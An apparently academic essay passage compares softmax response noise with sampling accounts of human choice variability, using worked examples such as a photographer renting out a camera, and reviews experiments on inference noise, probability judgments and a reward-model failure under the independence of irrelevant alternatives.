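A person who imagines a few outcomes at their true probabilities will be too timid about lottery tickets, because the prize rarely comes to mind. For the same reason, she will be too bold when the rare outcome is a disaster. Suppose a photographer can rent out her camera for a day. With probability 0.99 the borrower returns it and she makes £10. With probability 0.01 the camera never comes back and she loses £2,000. Her average result is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −£10.10, so she should keep the camera at home, which is worth 0. (To keep the arithmetic simple, each pound is worth one unit of utility.)

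Suppose she pictures five rentals, averages the results, and rents out the camera if the average is above zero. If the camera comes back all five times, the average is £10. If it disappears even once, the average is at best (4 × 10 − 2,000)/5 = −£392. She therefore makes the worse choice, renting it out, whenever none of the five imagined rentals ends in a loss, which happens about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951).

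The softmax rule, applied to the true averages, can't produce this behaviour. It gives renting a probability of 1/(1 + exp(10.1β)), which is 47% at β = 0.01, 27% at β = 0.1 and 0.004% at β = 1. At every positive β she rents out the camera, the worse option, less than half the time, and she does so less often as β rises.

Drawing more samples helps the photographer slowly and unevenly. She needs 69 samples before she rents out the camera less than half the time, and with 200 she still rents it out 13% of the time. With 202 samples, that rises to 40%, because one loss of £2,000 no longer outweighs the £2,010 from the other 201 rentals, and she refuses only if she pictures at least two losses. Raising β, by contrast, always makes a softmax chooser more reliable.

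The 95% figure holds only if she samples outcomes at their true probabilities. Under the utility-weighted sampling proposed by Lieder and colleagues, each sample has a 67% chance of being the loss, and with five samples she rents out the camera only 21% of the time. A softmax chooser with β = 0.13 would rent it out equally often. Sampling therefore differs most from softmax for people who don't give extreme outcomes extra attention. In the comparisons below, the photographer draws five samples at the true probabilities unless stated otherwise.

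### What the noise depends on

Softmax gives any two options with the same expected value the same choice probability. A bet that wins £100 or loses £120.20 with equal probability has the same expected value as the rental, −£10.10, and so does a plain fee of £10.10. At β = 0.1, a softmax chooser therefore accepts each of the three 27% of the time when the alternative is 0. The photographer accepts the rental 95% of the time and the bet 50% of the time (whenever she pictures at least three wins), but she never accepts the fee. Reversing the signs of the rental's payoffs gives a ticket that usually loses £10 but wins £2,000 with probability 0.01. She buys it only 5% of the time, although it is worth £10.10 on average.

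Knowing how widely the outcomes vary is not enough to predict her choices either, because with only five samples the exact shape of the distribution matters. The rental's outcomes have a standard deviation of about £200. If the average of five samples followed a bell curve with the corresponding spread, she would rent out the camera 46% of the time, not 95%. The bell curve is a good approximation only if she draws enough samples to expect several losses, which would take hundreds.

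Sampling outcomes produces no noise when the outcomes are certain. If one shop offers the photographer £3 for an old camera strap and another offers £2, every sample favours the first shop and she always sells to it. A softmax chooser sells to the first shop 73% of the time at β = 1 and only 52% at β = 0.1. This difference applies only to people who sample outcomes. In decision by sampling, even a certain £3 can seem like a lot one day and very little the next.

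The two kinds of noise also respond differently to the size of the stakes. Suppose the photographer's camera is now worth £20,000 and she can rent it out for £100. All the payoffs are ten times larger than before, so every sample average is too, but its sign doesn't change. She still rents out the camera 95% of the time. For a softmax chooser with β = 0.1, the probability of renting it out falls from 27% to 0.004%. Softmax with a fixed β thus predicts that higher stakes will almost eliminate this mistake, even if the person thinks no harder.

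People may draw more samples when more is at stake, as Vul and colleagues argue. But doubling the photographer's samples to ten would only reduce her rentals to 90%. She would need to draw far more samples for the expensive camera to match the softmax prediction.

### Options that are worse whatever happens

The sample-based agent described by Vul and colleagues judges every action on the same sampled states of the world. It chooses the action a with the highest total

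U(a; s₁) + U(a; s₂) + … + U(a; sₖ),

where s₁ to sₖ are the sampled states. If one action is worse than another in every state, its total is lower for any set of samples, so the agent never chooses it.

Suppose the photographer can rent to the same borrower through either of two websites, and the second charges £1 more, so she makes £9 or loses £2,001 there. Whatever rentals she imagines, the second site leaves her £1 worse off in each one, so she never uses it. A softmax chooser who has to pick one of the websites uses the more expensive one 48% of the time at β = 0.1 and 27% of the time at β = 1.

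The photographer loses this protection if she pictures a separate set of rentals for each website. She then picks the more expensive site whenever she imagines more losses for the cheaper one, which happens 4.7% of the time. So two people who draw the same number of samples at the same probabilities can make different mistakes, depending on whether they use the same samples for every option.

Shared states help only when one option is worse in every state. One of the dominated gambles described by Sanborn and colleagues gives a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10, while the better gamble reverses those two chances. If a separate wheel decides each gamble, the worse one will sometimes pay more. Someone who imagined one spin of each wheel, and tossed a coin when the payoffs tied, would choose the worse gamble 49% of the time and contradict herself on about half of all repeated choices.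 Real people rarely contradicted themselves, so they evidently don't choose between such gambles this way. They may imagine the same luck for both gambles, as BEAST assumes, or just notice that one gamble is better.

### Mistakes that recur across choices

Reusing samples can also link separate decisions. Suppose ten people like the first borrower ask to rent the camera, each on a different day. If the photographer pictures five new rentals each time, she says yes to all ten with probability 0.951¹⁰, or about 60%, and she almost never refuses all of them. If she pictures five rentals once and applies the result to everyone, she says yes to all ten 95% of the time and refuses all ten 5% of the time. Either way, she accepts 95% of requests on average.

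These two cases would have the same overall rate of acceptance but different patterns across the ten requests. Softmax with independent errors can't produce the all-or-nothing pattern at any rate of acceptance. The category-learning data had this kind of pattern, with most people's answers following a single rule.

How much people can reuse a sample depends on what they sampled. Vul and colleagues point out that an abstract hypothesis, such as a rule for classifying objects, applies to many later questions, whereas a specific state of the world does not. Imagining today's traffic on the bridge is of little use tomorrow, but a belief that borrowers are honest could affect years of rentals. Sampling noise should therefore produce the most persistent mistakes when people sample general beliefs.

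### Adding a near-copy of an option

Economists and psychologists have a name for the fact that the softmax odds between two options don't depend on what else is available: the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Formally, if x and y both belong to the sets A and B, then

P(x | A) / P(y | A) = P(x | B) / P(y | B).

This independence condition comes close to defining the softmax rule. In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) restate a 1959 theorem by Luce that if a person chooses every option with positive probability and her choices satisfy the condition, then some set of values reproduces all her choice probabilities through the softmax formula. If her choices violate the condition, no fixed set of values will make the formula fit them.

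*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows why the condition is implausible for text. Suppose a chatbot guesses someone's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. The answers "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices. If we add "feline" as a third answer, the softmax rule gives each answer a third. But "feline" means the same as "cat", so "dog" should keep its half while "cat" and "feline" split the other.

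The softmax rule behaves this way because it is equivalent to adding an independent random error to each option's value and choosing the option with the highest total. The errors must follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell-shaped curve. A synonym gets its own error, which gives the same option a second chance at the highest total.

Suppose the photographer can use a second website identical to the first. At β = 0.1, a softmax chooser's probability of renting out the camera rises from 27% to 42%. A third site raises it to 52%, so she is more likely than not to do something that loses £10.10 on average, just because there are more ways to do it. If the photographer instead judges all the sites on the same imagined rentals, they look equally good or bad each time, so she still rents out the camera 95% of the time and divides her rentals among the sites. Bobu and colleagues found a similar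 pattern when they added near-copies of a path, although their experiment didn't test whether people were sampling.

The independence condition can mislead reward models. Xu and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer, one preferred by 60% of people and the other by 40%. When people choose between one answer of each kind, a softmax reward model correctly scores the first kind higher. When they choose among two answers of the first kind and one of the second, the 60% is split evenly between the first two. Each gets 30% and the third gets 40%, so the model scores the less popular kind higher.

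They reproduced this failure with real text. For a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, they collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the human judges, who preferred the informative answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs predicted about 70% of choices correctly on new pairs. When each training question instead had one short answer and three informative ones, each informative answer received about 23% of the choices and the short one received 30%. The model trained on these choices did worse than chance on the same test. Most RLHF systems learn from pairs, which avoids this particular problem.

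In these examples the variation comes from differences between people, but the arithmetic is the same for one person whose purposes vary. If she imagines wanting a quick answer 30% of the time and a detailed one 70%, three detailed answers will split her choices in the same way.

Sampling outcomes is no better than softmax at explaining the attraction effect, in which adding a car that is similar to another but slightly worse makes the better one more popular. Someone who samples outcomes in effect gives each option a value that varies from one occasion to the next, then chooses the option with the highest value. Adding an option can't make an existing one come out highest more often.

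Variability in what people notice can also explain it. In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019) assume that people have fixed preferences but notice different options on different occasions. Suppose a shopper prefers jam A to jam B but overlooks A half the time. If a new jar beside A draws her eye to that part of the shelf, she may notice A every time, and A's share rises from 50% to 100%. The model's only restriction on attention is that removing an option can't make people less likely to consider a set of options that didn't include it.

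### When both rules give the same probabilities

In some tasks the two kinds of noise are impossible to tell apart from choice frequencies. Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, and a person draws samples until one answer is T samples ahead. If each sample favours answer A with probability p, her probability of choosing A follows the same formula as in Stewart and Simpson's point-counting model of gambles. Vul and colleagues write it as

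q = p^T / (p^T + (1 − p)^T).

The formula follows from pairing up sequences of samples. Swapping every sample for A with one for B, and vice versa, turns a sequence that ends with A ahead by T into one that ends with B ahead by T. The original has T more samples for A than for B, so it is (p/(1 − p))^T times as likely as the swapped sequence. This ratio is the same for every pair, so the overall odds of choosing A are also (p/(1 − p))^T.

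We can rewrite the formula as

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−T [ln p − ln(1 − p)])).

This is the softmax rule with inverse temperature β = T, where the value of each answer is the logarithm of its posterior probability. With p = 0.7, raising T from 1 to 3 raises the person's chance of choosing A from 70% to 93%. When T = 1, she decides on a single sample, so probability matching is the same as softmax on log probabilities with β = 1, for any number of answers.

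A person who draws a fixed number of samples nearly follows the same rule. If she goes with the majority of three, the inverse temperature that reproduces her choices is 1.51 when p = 0.6, 1.52 when p = 0.7 and 1.61 when p = 0.9. Distinguishing her from someone with a constant inverse temperature of about 1.5 would take a great many choices.

However, the "value" in this formula is the logarithm of a probability of being right, not an expected utility. The two can rank the options in opposite orders when some mistakes are worse than others. If the photographer counts votes instead of averaging pounds, 99% of her samples favour renting out the camera. She rents it out 99% of the time with T = 1 and 99.99% with T = 2, so more thought makes her choices slightly worse. With utility-weighted sampling, her vote count reflects the stakes, and she rents it out 33% of the time with T = 1 and 20% with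 T = 2.

Softmax can also emerge from how people search through a set of options. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider someone who doesn't yet know how much she values each option and has limited time to find out. Their example is a choice among four printed QR codes, each paying one euro per black square. The best has 248 black squares and another has 232. A person with time to check only four squares of each code could easily pick the one with 232 and earn €16 less.

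In their model of such choices, the person starts with one option as her provisional favourite and looks at another, usually one nearby. She gathers noisy evidence about which is better until the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold β. The winner becomes her provisional favourite and she looks at another option. When time runs out, she takes whichever option is then her favourite. Provided that she starts each comparison without a bias, option a beats option b with probability

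exp(β v(a)) / (exp(β v(a)) + exp(β v(b))).

If she searches for long enough, her chance of holding each option settles at its softmax probability for the whole set, whichever option she looked at first. At those probabilities, she switches from a to b as often as from b to a, so the probabilities stay the same. This holds only if she is as likely to consider b while holding a as to consider a while holding b.

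The choices match softmax exactly only in the limit of a very long search. With a short deadline, she may not finish her first comparison and will then choose the option she started with. To see how long the search needs to be, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues simulated choices among eight snacks 10,000 times in each condition, using thresholds estimated from an earlier experiment with people. After 4 or 12 simulated seconds, the results were almost indistinguishable from softmax. In the simulations where all eight snacks differed in value, softmax picks the best one 57% of the time with the 4-second threshold and 76% with the 12-second one. These simulations show that a short search can produce softmax choices, but not that people search this way. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) describes a similar search with a random limit on the number of comparisons.

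Here the noise arises while the person compares the options, not when she selects a response, so a good fit to the softmax rule does not prove that there is response noise. The search produces softmax choice probabilities because the evidence is equally noisy for every pair of options. In the photographer's choice, the noise comes from variation in the possible outcomes, so it is large for the rental and absent for the strap.

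### Sampling first and softmax afterwards

A person may both evaluate her options on a few samples and choose unreliably between them. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, analyses this combination in a large population where each person's payoff depends on what others do. Each person observes k others at random, estimates what each action would pay if everyone behaved like those k people, and applies the softmax rule to the estimates. If w is the mix of actions she observes and F(a; w) is the estimated payoff of action a, her probability of choosing a is

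the average over w of exp(F(a; w)/η) / Σ exp(F(b; w)/η).

The noise level η is 1/β. As k grows, the formula approaches the ordinary softmax rule, and as η shrinks, it approaches choosing the option that looks best in the sample. The samples are observations of real people, but the formula works the same way for imagined outcomes.

Osawa found that sampling noise makes choices more random and also changes the payoffs people appear to be responding to. Suppose one option is better by 1 and β = 1, so a softmax chooser who knows this picks it 73% of the time. Now suppose that sampling makes the gap look like 0 half the time and 2 the other half. Her estimate is right on average, but she picks the better option 50% of the time when the gap looks like 0 and 88% when it looks like 2. Overall she picks it 69% of the time, as would a softmax chooser who thinks the gap is 0.8.

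This happens because the softmax curve flattens once an option is clearly ahead, so overestimating its payoff raises its chance of being chosen by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. For two actions whose payoffs depend linearly on the mix of actions in the population, Osawa shows that sampling error shifts choices towards the worse one when the sample size k is large. With more actions, it favours those whose estimated payoffs vary most relative to the others. This "variance premium", as Osawa calls it, halves when k doubles and disappears when everyone in the population does the same thing, since any sample then gives the correct payoffs.

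A second distortion, the curvature premium, can arise when payoffs are not linear. Suppose drivers choose between two roads. The delay on the first equals the share of drivers using it, and the delay on the second is twice the square of its share. If half the drivers use each road, both delays are 0.5. But a driver who estimates the shares from five other drivers will, on average, estimate the second road's delay at 0.6, because squaring magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. She will therefore avoid that road more than she should. This distortion depends on how people form their estimates. The photographer averages payoffs directly, so her estimates are right on average and she has no curvature premium.

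The two premiums describe behaviour well only when sampling noise is small compared with softmax noise. Osawa notes that if η = 0.1 in a game with payoffs of around one, k may need to be in the hundreds. The photographer's sample is far smaller. If she pictures five rentals and then applies the softmax rule with β = 0.1, she rents out the camera 0.951 × 0.731 = 70% of the time, compared with 27% if she knew the true average. Symmetric errors, like those in the example with a gap of 0 or 2, can weaken a preference for the better option but never reverse it. The photographer's preference reverses because her errors are lopsided, with most samples making renting look slightly too good and a few making it look terrible.

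Small samples can also change what a whole population ends up doing. In one of Osawa's examples, two people each get a payoff of 2 if both use a new technology, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if they use different ones. With full information and little softmax noise, almost everyone could keep using either technology. If people observe only three others, a single user of the new technology among them is enough to make it look as good as the old one. Osawa proves that when people observe three or fewer others, the population has only one equilibrium, and that almost everyone in this equilibrium uses the new technology when softmax noise is low. When people observe four or more, the population can again keep using the old one.

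Osawa also notes that softmax errors are independent across actions, while a single unrepresentative sample distorts the estimated payoffs of all actions at once. The size and shape of the sampling errors also depend on what the population is doing, so in general we can't describe sampling by adding an error with a fixed distribution to each true payoff. There is some evidence that this matters for real behaviour. In a 2008 comparison by Selten and Chmura, which Osawa cites, models with sampling often predicted people's play in simple games better than a model based on softmax noise.

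The table compares softmax on true expected values with the photographer's method of averaging five outcomes, using the same imagined states for every option.

| Situation | Softmax on true expected values | Averaging five sampled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rental worth −£10.10 on average, against 0 | Accepts less than 50% of the time at every positive β | Accepts 95% of the time |
| What matters about an option | Its expected value | Its whole distribution of outcomes |
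| A certain £3 against a certain £2 | Takes £3 73% of the time at β = 1 | Always takes £3 |
| All the rental's payoffs multiplied by ten | Acceptance falls from 27% to 0.004% at β = 0.1 | Acceptance stays at 95% |
| Choice of two websites, one £1 worse in every state | Picks the worse one 48% of the time at β = 0.1 | Never picks the worse one |
| Ten similar requests | Independent errors | Independent errors with new samples, the same error every time with reused ones |
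| Identical second website added | Acceptance rises from 27% to 42% at β = 0.1 | Acceptance stays at 95% |

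## Experiments on where the variability arises

A person who keeps drawing samples until one answer is far enough ahead can choose each option with the same probability as a softmax chooser. Researchers therefore can't tell where the variability comes from just by counting how often people choose each option. They need experiments in which noise at different stages would have different effects.

Suppose the diner reads some online reviews before booking a table. She might misread a rating (noise in perception), read every rating correctly but combine them imprecisely (noise in inference), or reach the right conclusion and then tap the wrong restaurant (response noise). If she always reads five reviews, her choices alone won't reveal which of these happened. But every extra review gives her another chance to misread or miscombine, whereas she taps only once. If n is the number of reviews,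 the variance of her errors is roughly

V(n) = n(s² + c²) + r²,

where s² is the variance from misreading one review, c² is the variance from combining it with the others, and r² is the variance of the response noise. If she reads 16 reviews instead of two, the first term becomes eight times as large while r² stays the same. Telling s² from c² takes something more, such as a separate test of how well she reads ratings.

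### Adding up evidence from cards

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments in which participants saw between two and 16 striped patterns, called cards, at about three per second, and then judged which of two decks the cards came from. Cards in the two decks tended to tilt 45 degrees in opposite directions, but both decks contained cards at every tilt. Even a card with the typical tilt of one deck was only 2.7 times as likely to come from that deck as from the other, so people had to combine several cards to do well. An ideal observer would take the logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods for each card, add up the results and choose the deck with more evidence. In other sessions, people chose among three decks.

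The variance of people's choices around the ideal ones increased almost in a straight line with the number of cards. Response noise alone can't explain this, because it would be the same after 16 cards as after two. (People still became more accurate with more cards, because the evidence grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation of the noise only with its square root.)

Misperceiving the tilts can't explain people's mistakes either. If it were the only source of error, the threshold for reliably telling two tilts apart would have to be 19 degrees with two decks and 23 degrees with three. Other studies of similar patterns find thresholds about a tenth as large, and adding a deck shouldn't make people see the tilts less accurately. In a second experiment, a tone sometimes signaled that participants should judge only the last card. Their threshold on those trials was 2.4 degrees, but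 it would have to be nearly nine times as large to account for their mistakes on full sequences.

When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted all three kinds of noise together, inference noise accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second, while response noise accounted for about 5% and 3%. With only the estimated inference noise, people in the first experiment would have departed from the ideal choice 13% of the time, compared with 3% with only response noise and 2% with only perceptual noise.

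What looks like noise in inference could still be a fixed mistake, such as always giving too much weight to the last card. A third experiment tested this by showing people each sequence twice without telling them. Someone with a fixed bias would make the same mistake both times, while someone with random noise would often give different answers. This test covers even biases that nobody has thought of, as long as they stay the same throughout the experiment. Fixed biases accounted for 33% of the departures from the ideal with two decks and 37% with three. People did give too much weight to the last few cards and to tilts near vertical or horizontal. Almost all the rest was random noise in inference, which in the two-deck task lost about 29% of the information in each card.

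The simplest sampling theory, in which people work out the exact posterior from the cards and then draw one sample from it to decide, does badly in this task. That sample is drawn only once, however many cards people have seen, so Drugowitsch and colleagues count its variability as response noise, of which they found very little. Sampling could explain the results only if it happens while people are processing the cards, for example if they use a few samples to interpret each card or add it up with the others.

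Drugowitsch and colleagues mention this possibility alongside two others. The running total might drift while people hold it in memory, or the brain might not have time to process each card fully before the next one arrives. Showing the cards faster could distinguish between these two explanations. It should reduce the noise if memory drifts, since people would remember the total for less time, and increase the noise if processing is too slow.

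### When response noise matters more

People choosing between cards gain nothing by picking the deck they think is less likely, but in many other tasks, trying an option that looks worse can teach them something. Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023) studied such a task in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*. People chose repeatedly between two options and learned their values from the rewards. The model included noise in how people updated the values and softmax noise in how they chose.

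Learning noise and softmax noise have different effects over time. If a person updates a value incorrectly, the error stays in memory and can lead to the same mistake several times in a row. Softmax noise is new on each trial, so it makes people switch back and forth. Among 154 participants, those with more softmax noise switched much more often (correlation 0.71), whereas those with more learning noise switched slightly less often (−0.14). Models with only one kind of noise fitted worse. When the better option kept changing, people's softmax noise increased and their learning noise decreased. A second group of 142 people showed the same changes.

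Softmax noise can therefore be a real part of people's behaviour, not just a stand-in for noise in inference. Some of it may also be useful, since people whose options keep changing have good reason to check ones they have been avoiding.

### Variability that follows the shape of the posterior

Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, studied the form of people's errors in a task that did not require them to remember probabilities. Twenty-four participants saw a line of 100 dots, which stood for children in a courtyard. One child had thrown a ball, and where it landed roughly indicated which one. Participants moved a cursor to where they thought the child was. The dots formed a different pattern on each trial, such as a single cluster, a lopsided cluster or two separate clusters.

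An ideal participant would combine the dots with the landing point to get a posterior for the child's position, and then aim for the place most likely to capture the child. Real participants' aims varied more than this. In the model that fitted best, the chance of aiming at position x is proportional to

(posterior probability of x)^κ.

With κ = 1, the person is probability matching, as if she had drawn one sample and aimed at it. As κ increases, her aims cluster more tightly around the most likely position. Acerbi and colleagues report that the median κ was 6.4 and that most people's values fell between 1.8 and 14. At 6.4, a person aims at a position 84 times as often as at one half as likely. This formula is the softmax rule applied to log probabilities, with κ as the inverse temperature.

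In the best model, people also misjudged the patterns of dots, typically misestimating a cluster's width by a factor of up to 1.6, and had a lapse of attention on about 3% of trials. Adding noise to people's perception of where the ball landed did not improve the fit.

Acerbi and colleagues ruled out two simple sampling strategies. One-sample matching fitted very badly, and averaging several samples also did poorly, particularly when there were two clusters. Someone who averages one sample from each cluster will aim at the gap between the clusters, where there may be no children. In trials where the posterior was far from bell-shaped, the κ model had a 64% chance of being the best description of a randomly chosen person, compared with 10% for averaging. The data are still consistent with a person drawing a few samples and aiming where most of them fall.

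These results are also consistent with people not sampling at all. Acerbi and colleagues simulated people who approximate the posterior from a few samples, and others who represent the whole posterior but with random noise. The distribution of where they aimed was almost the same in both groups, and the κ formula described both very well. People who deliberately try different positions could also behave similarly. The experiment therefore shows that people's choices vary more when the posterior is wider, but it can't show why.

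### How much repeated judgments vary

Asking people for probabilities directly provides another test. Suppose we ask a woman several times how likely it is to rain on a random day in England. If she recalls N days each time and reports the proportion that were wet, the variance of her answers is

P(1 − P)/N,

where P is the probability that a day she recalls is wet. The variance is largest when P is 0.5 and falls to zero when P is 0 or 1. If she instead had a fixed opinion and reported it with a constant amount of response noise, her answers would vary about equally across the scale, except close to the ends.

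People's repeated judgments do vary most in the middle of the scale. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, used this pattern to compare two sampling theories. Both try to explain why people's probabilities tend to be less extreme than they should be. In one theory, called probability theory plus noise, people misread each remembered instance with probability d, so that they sometimes count a wet day as dry. In the other, called the Bayesian sampler, people count correctly but then correct for having a small sample. If S of the N remembered days were wet, the person reports

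(S + b)/(N + 2b),

where b sets the size of the correction. Someone who draws one ball from an urn, sees that it is red and uses b = 1 would estimate that two-thirds of the balls are red, not all of them.

With d = b/(N + 2b), both theories predict the same average judgment, m = (1 − 2d)P + d, but different amounts of variability. Suppose the woman draws five samples, b = 1 (so d = 1/7), and we ask about something that happens every time. Her average answer is 86% under either theory. If she sometimes misreads her memories, her answers have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If she counts correctly and then adjusts, she gets five out of five every time and always says 86%.

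The general formulas are

variance = m(1 − m)/N if people misread memories, and
variance = [m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)]/N if they correct for small samples.

Plotting the variance against m(1 − m) therefore gives a straight line with slope 1/N in both cases. A slope of 0.2, for example, would mean five samples. The line passes through zero if people misread memories and starts below zero if they correct for small samples. Constant response noise would raise the whole line, so it can't make the line start below zero.

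Sundh and colleagues applied this method to existing and new judgments and found that people use a small number of samples and then adjust the result, as in the Bayesian sampler. An earlier method, which compared the full distributions of answers, had given implausibly large estimates of the number of samples. The new estimates still depend on the assumption that the samples are independent, and would be too low if each sample resembled the last.

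Processes other than sampling can also make judgments vary most near 50%. Suppose a person represents a probability as log odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), with a constant amount of random noise. When she converts this back into a percentage, the noise has less effect near 0 and 100. For small amounts of noise, the variance is proportional to P²(1 − P)², so it is 13% as large at P = 0.9 as at P = 0.5, whereas simple sampling predicts 36%. Comparing these two predictions with people's judgments would be a stricter test than checking that the variance peaks near 50%.

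Probability judgments don't always vary most around 50%. In five experiments on dice rolls, Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024) found that people's judgments were biased downwards and varied most below 50%. The Bayesian sampler can reproduce this if its correction pulls judgments towards a low value instead of towards 50%, but this adds another adjustable parameter to the model.

### Forecasting a random walk

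Researchers can use forecasts to separate a person's own variability from changes in what she is predicting. Spicer, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *How Do People Predict a Random Walk?*, studied forecasts of a series in which each new value is the last one plus a random step. The best forecast is often the latest value, so an ideal forecaster's predictions would change exactly as much as the series does.

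People's predictions changed more than this and sometimes jumped a long way. Spicer, Zhu and colleagues compared several explanations, including Bayesian prediction, learning from past errors, and sampling. The sampling models did best for the group as a whole and for individuals, according to a University of Warwick summary. In a review of this work, Sanborn and colleagues add that the models also allowed for response noise, but that it played only a minor role.

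The sizes of the jumps are hard to explain with ordinary response noise. When one participant tapped out three-second intervals 1,000 times, jumps that would have been three standard deviations from the mean under a normal distribution were about five away. Jumps also tended to be followed by others of similar size, as in financial markets.

Sanborn and colleagues explain these patterns with a sampling method that statisticians developed for distributions with several peaks. It runs several searches at once. One stays close to probable values, while the others move more freely and occasionally swap places with it, which produces a large jump. The match with human behavior is more impressive because the method wasn't designed to imitate people. However, Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need something more to produce jumps as extreme as people's, such as a distribution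 in which extreme values are fairly common.

### Rules that look like noise

Modellers call behaviour noisy when they can't predict it, so any rule they have missed looks like noise. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, give the example of someone who usually prefers one restaurant but goes elsewhere when a former partner is walking in. A researcher who didn't know about the former partner would think the choice was random.

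Wang and Wilson tested for such rules with a game in which students chose between two slot machines. In each round, the students first made four plays that the experimenters had chosen, and then had either one or six free choices. Trying the less familiar machine made more sense with six choices left than with one. Each student saw an average of 65 rounds twice, several minutes apart, with the same four plays and the same payouts. Wang and Wilson analysed the first free choice in each round for 65 of the 80 students, leaving out the 15 who hadn't done clearly better than chance.

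Suppose a student picks the machine with the lower average 20% of the time. She will contradict herself on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of repeated rounds if she does so at random, and never if she is following a rule that depends only on the payouts. Wang and Wilson's students contradicted themselves often, but less often than they would have if all the noise were random.

To measure the two parts, Wang and Wilson assumed that a student chooses the right-hand machine when

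ΔR + AΔI + b + n_det + n_ran > 0.

ΔR is how much more the right-hand machine has paid on average, ΔI is whether it would provide more information, A is how much the student values information, and b is a preference for one side. The noise terms are n_det, which is the same when a round is repeated, and n_ran, which is new each time. n_det made up 14.25% of the noise variance, with a 95% interval from 4.90% to 28.81%.

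This is a minimum, because the method counts only rules that depend on what happened within a round. The student's choice could also depend on where she was looking or what she remembered from earlier rounds, but the method would count those effects as random. It also tends to underestimate the repeating part, recovering only 68% of the true standard deviation on average in simulations. If the real estimate is too low by the same factor, the share is about a quarter.

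Hidden rules thus seem to explain less of the variability here than the third that Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed to fixed biases, though the two figures measure different things. Wang and Wilson had already accounted for the students' interest in information and their preference for one side, whereas Drugowitsch and colleagues counted every fixed departure from the ideal.

Both kinds of noise also increased by a similar factor when students had six choices left instead of one. Wang and Wilson point out that this would happen if students gave less weight to the rewards they had seen. Halving that weight would double both kinds of noise relative to it. Students may therefore explore by giving past rewards less weight, without adding any randomness.

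Hidden rules are especially likely to depend on past trials. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* shows that if it takes effort to hold precise beliefs, the best strategy can amount to counting recent events and giving older ones less and less weight. A person who does this might answer the same question differently on two occasions because different events came before it, even if nothing in her mind is random.

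However, Sanborn and colleagues describe a study of gambles that makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Participants faced the same choices many times in a consistent order, so the previous question was the same each time. They still often made different choices between the 11th and 12th repetitions, when there should have been little left to learn.

### The case for sampling

Sanborn and colleagues argue that sampling is the best general explanation of these findings. The mind faces problems that are too complicated for exact Bayesian calculation, and statisticians usually deal with such problems by sampling. If the mind also sampled, its responses would vary even when it was working properly. It would also make some familiar errors. For example, people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which would happen if they began sampling near that number and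 stopped early.

Other explanations account for some of these findings. If people's tastes change slightly between choices, they will still rarely choose a dominated gamble, because it is worse for any reasonable tastes. Random arithmetic slips or changing rules of thumb could also produce noise, but Sanborn and colleagues object that neither explains why estimates occasionally jump by large amounts or stay correlated over many trials.

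They also suggest that sampling includes some of these rivals, since picking a rule at random is a form of sampling. This makes the theory more general but harder to test. If random arithmetic errors and randomly chosen rules both count as sampling, few kinds of mental noise could be evidence against it. Specific versions of the theory are more informative because experiments can contradict them. For example, Sanborn and colleagues report that simple sampling came only third in one comparison of models of perception.

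### Is an unreachable ideal the right place to start?

In many sampling theories, the mind approximates Bayesian inference because nobody can do it exactly. There is also a philosophical objection to this starting point, which is that coming closer to an unreachable ideal isn't always an improvement. In the two-cake model of baking times, for example, predictions get worse as people recall more cakes. A rule that looks nothing like Bayesian inference might give better answers for the same effort.

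The difficulty of exact inference also doesn't show that people must sample, because for some problems even approximating the probabilities is too hard, and sampling would not help. And a theorist who can choose the person's beliefs, the starting point of the search and the number of samples can describe almost any mistake as the result of approximate inference.

Defenders can reply that the ideal makes predictions that other theories do not. A sampling model predicts that people whose probability judgments are more coherent, meaning that they fit together as the laws of probability require, will also be more accurate, because taking more samples improves both. There is little reason to expect this if, as some psychologists hold, people can make accurate judgments without following those laws. The University of Warwick group tested poker novices, occasional players and experts, and found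 the predicted relationship. The result doesn't prove that the players were sampling, though, since experience could also have taught the experts to be both coherent and accurate.

*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends that researchers test both Bayesian inference and rules of thumb with and without noise in the calculations. This is fairer than the common practice of comparing a perfect Bayesian with a person who uses a rule of thumb, and taking mistakes as evidence for the rule. A noisy Bayesian would make mistakes too, and a person who follows a simple rule might also follow it imprecisely.

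People could also sample without approximating any ideal. Decision by sampling, for instance, does not require a true value for a person's comparisons to approximate. To infer a person's preferences, an observer would need to know that she samples, whether or not she is a Bayesian.

### Observations that could separate the theories

Experimenters could use rare outcomes to test whether people decide from a few samples or from a noisy picture of the whole posterior. With £10 to gain and £2,000 to lose, the photographer should refuse to rent out her camera if she thinks the chance of a loss is above about 0.5%. If her estimate is the true chance of 1% plus some symmetric noise, she will refuse more than half the time. If she pictures only five rentals, she will nearly always accept. Experimenters could give people many such choices and reverse the signs of the payoffs in half of them, to check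 that people aren't just fond of taking risks. The test would be less decisive if people think of rare outcomes too often, as they did when they typed out imagined results.

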